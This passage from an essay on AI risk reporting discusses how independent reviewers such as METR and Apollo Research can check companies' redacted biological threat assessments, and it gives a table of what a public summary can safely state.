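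METR's work on other risks shows how a confidential review of biological threat models could work. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, as well as a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions drew on evidence that readers couldn't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". A biosecurity reviewer could make the same kind of statement without revealing anything dangerous.

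Reviewers can also check whether a public summary makes more confident claims than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded that factor. A public report on biological risk could similarly change "we cannot rule this out" to "we think this is unlikely", and only someone who had read both versions would know.

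Redaction rights matter more in biology than in most areas because a company could justifiably remove much of the evidence from a biosecurity review. Readers might then be unable to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. As a partial remedy, Apollo Research negotiated an agreement with OpenAI that lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Any reviewer of a chemical or biological threat model should insist on the same right.

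### What a public summary can safely state

A summary can be useful without describing an attack. Anthropic's February report already contains most of what the checklist below asks for, but it describes resources only as "relatively modest", without saying whether that means $1,000 or $100,000. A rough figure would barely help an adversary and would let outsiders check whether the company's tests had a realistic budget.

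| Item | What to state | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary tier | Training, practical experience and group size, with each label defined | Details that identify people or groups under investigation |
| Aim | The general purpose and the minimum size of harm considered | Targets and attack scenarios |
| Assumed resources | Approximate money, time and type of facilities | Specific materials, equipment and suppliers |
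| Assumed access | Whether the adversary could use a jailbreak, an exemption, stolen weights or an open model, and which attackers are out of scope | Working jailbreaks and ways to pass the vetting |
| Evidence used | Who took part in the tests, the comparison group, the results and their uncertainty, and who reviewed them | Hazardous tasks and the answers to them |
| What would change the conclusion | The test results or incidents that would prompt a new assessment | Monitoring details that would help someone avoid detection |
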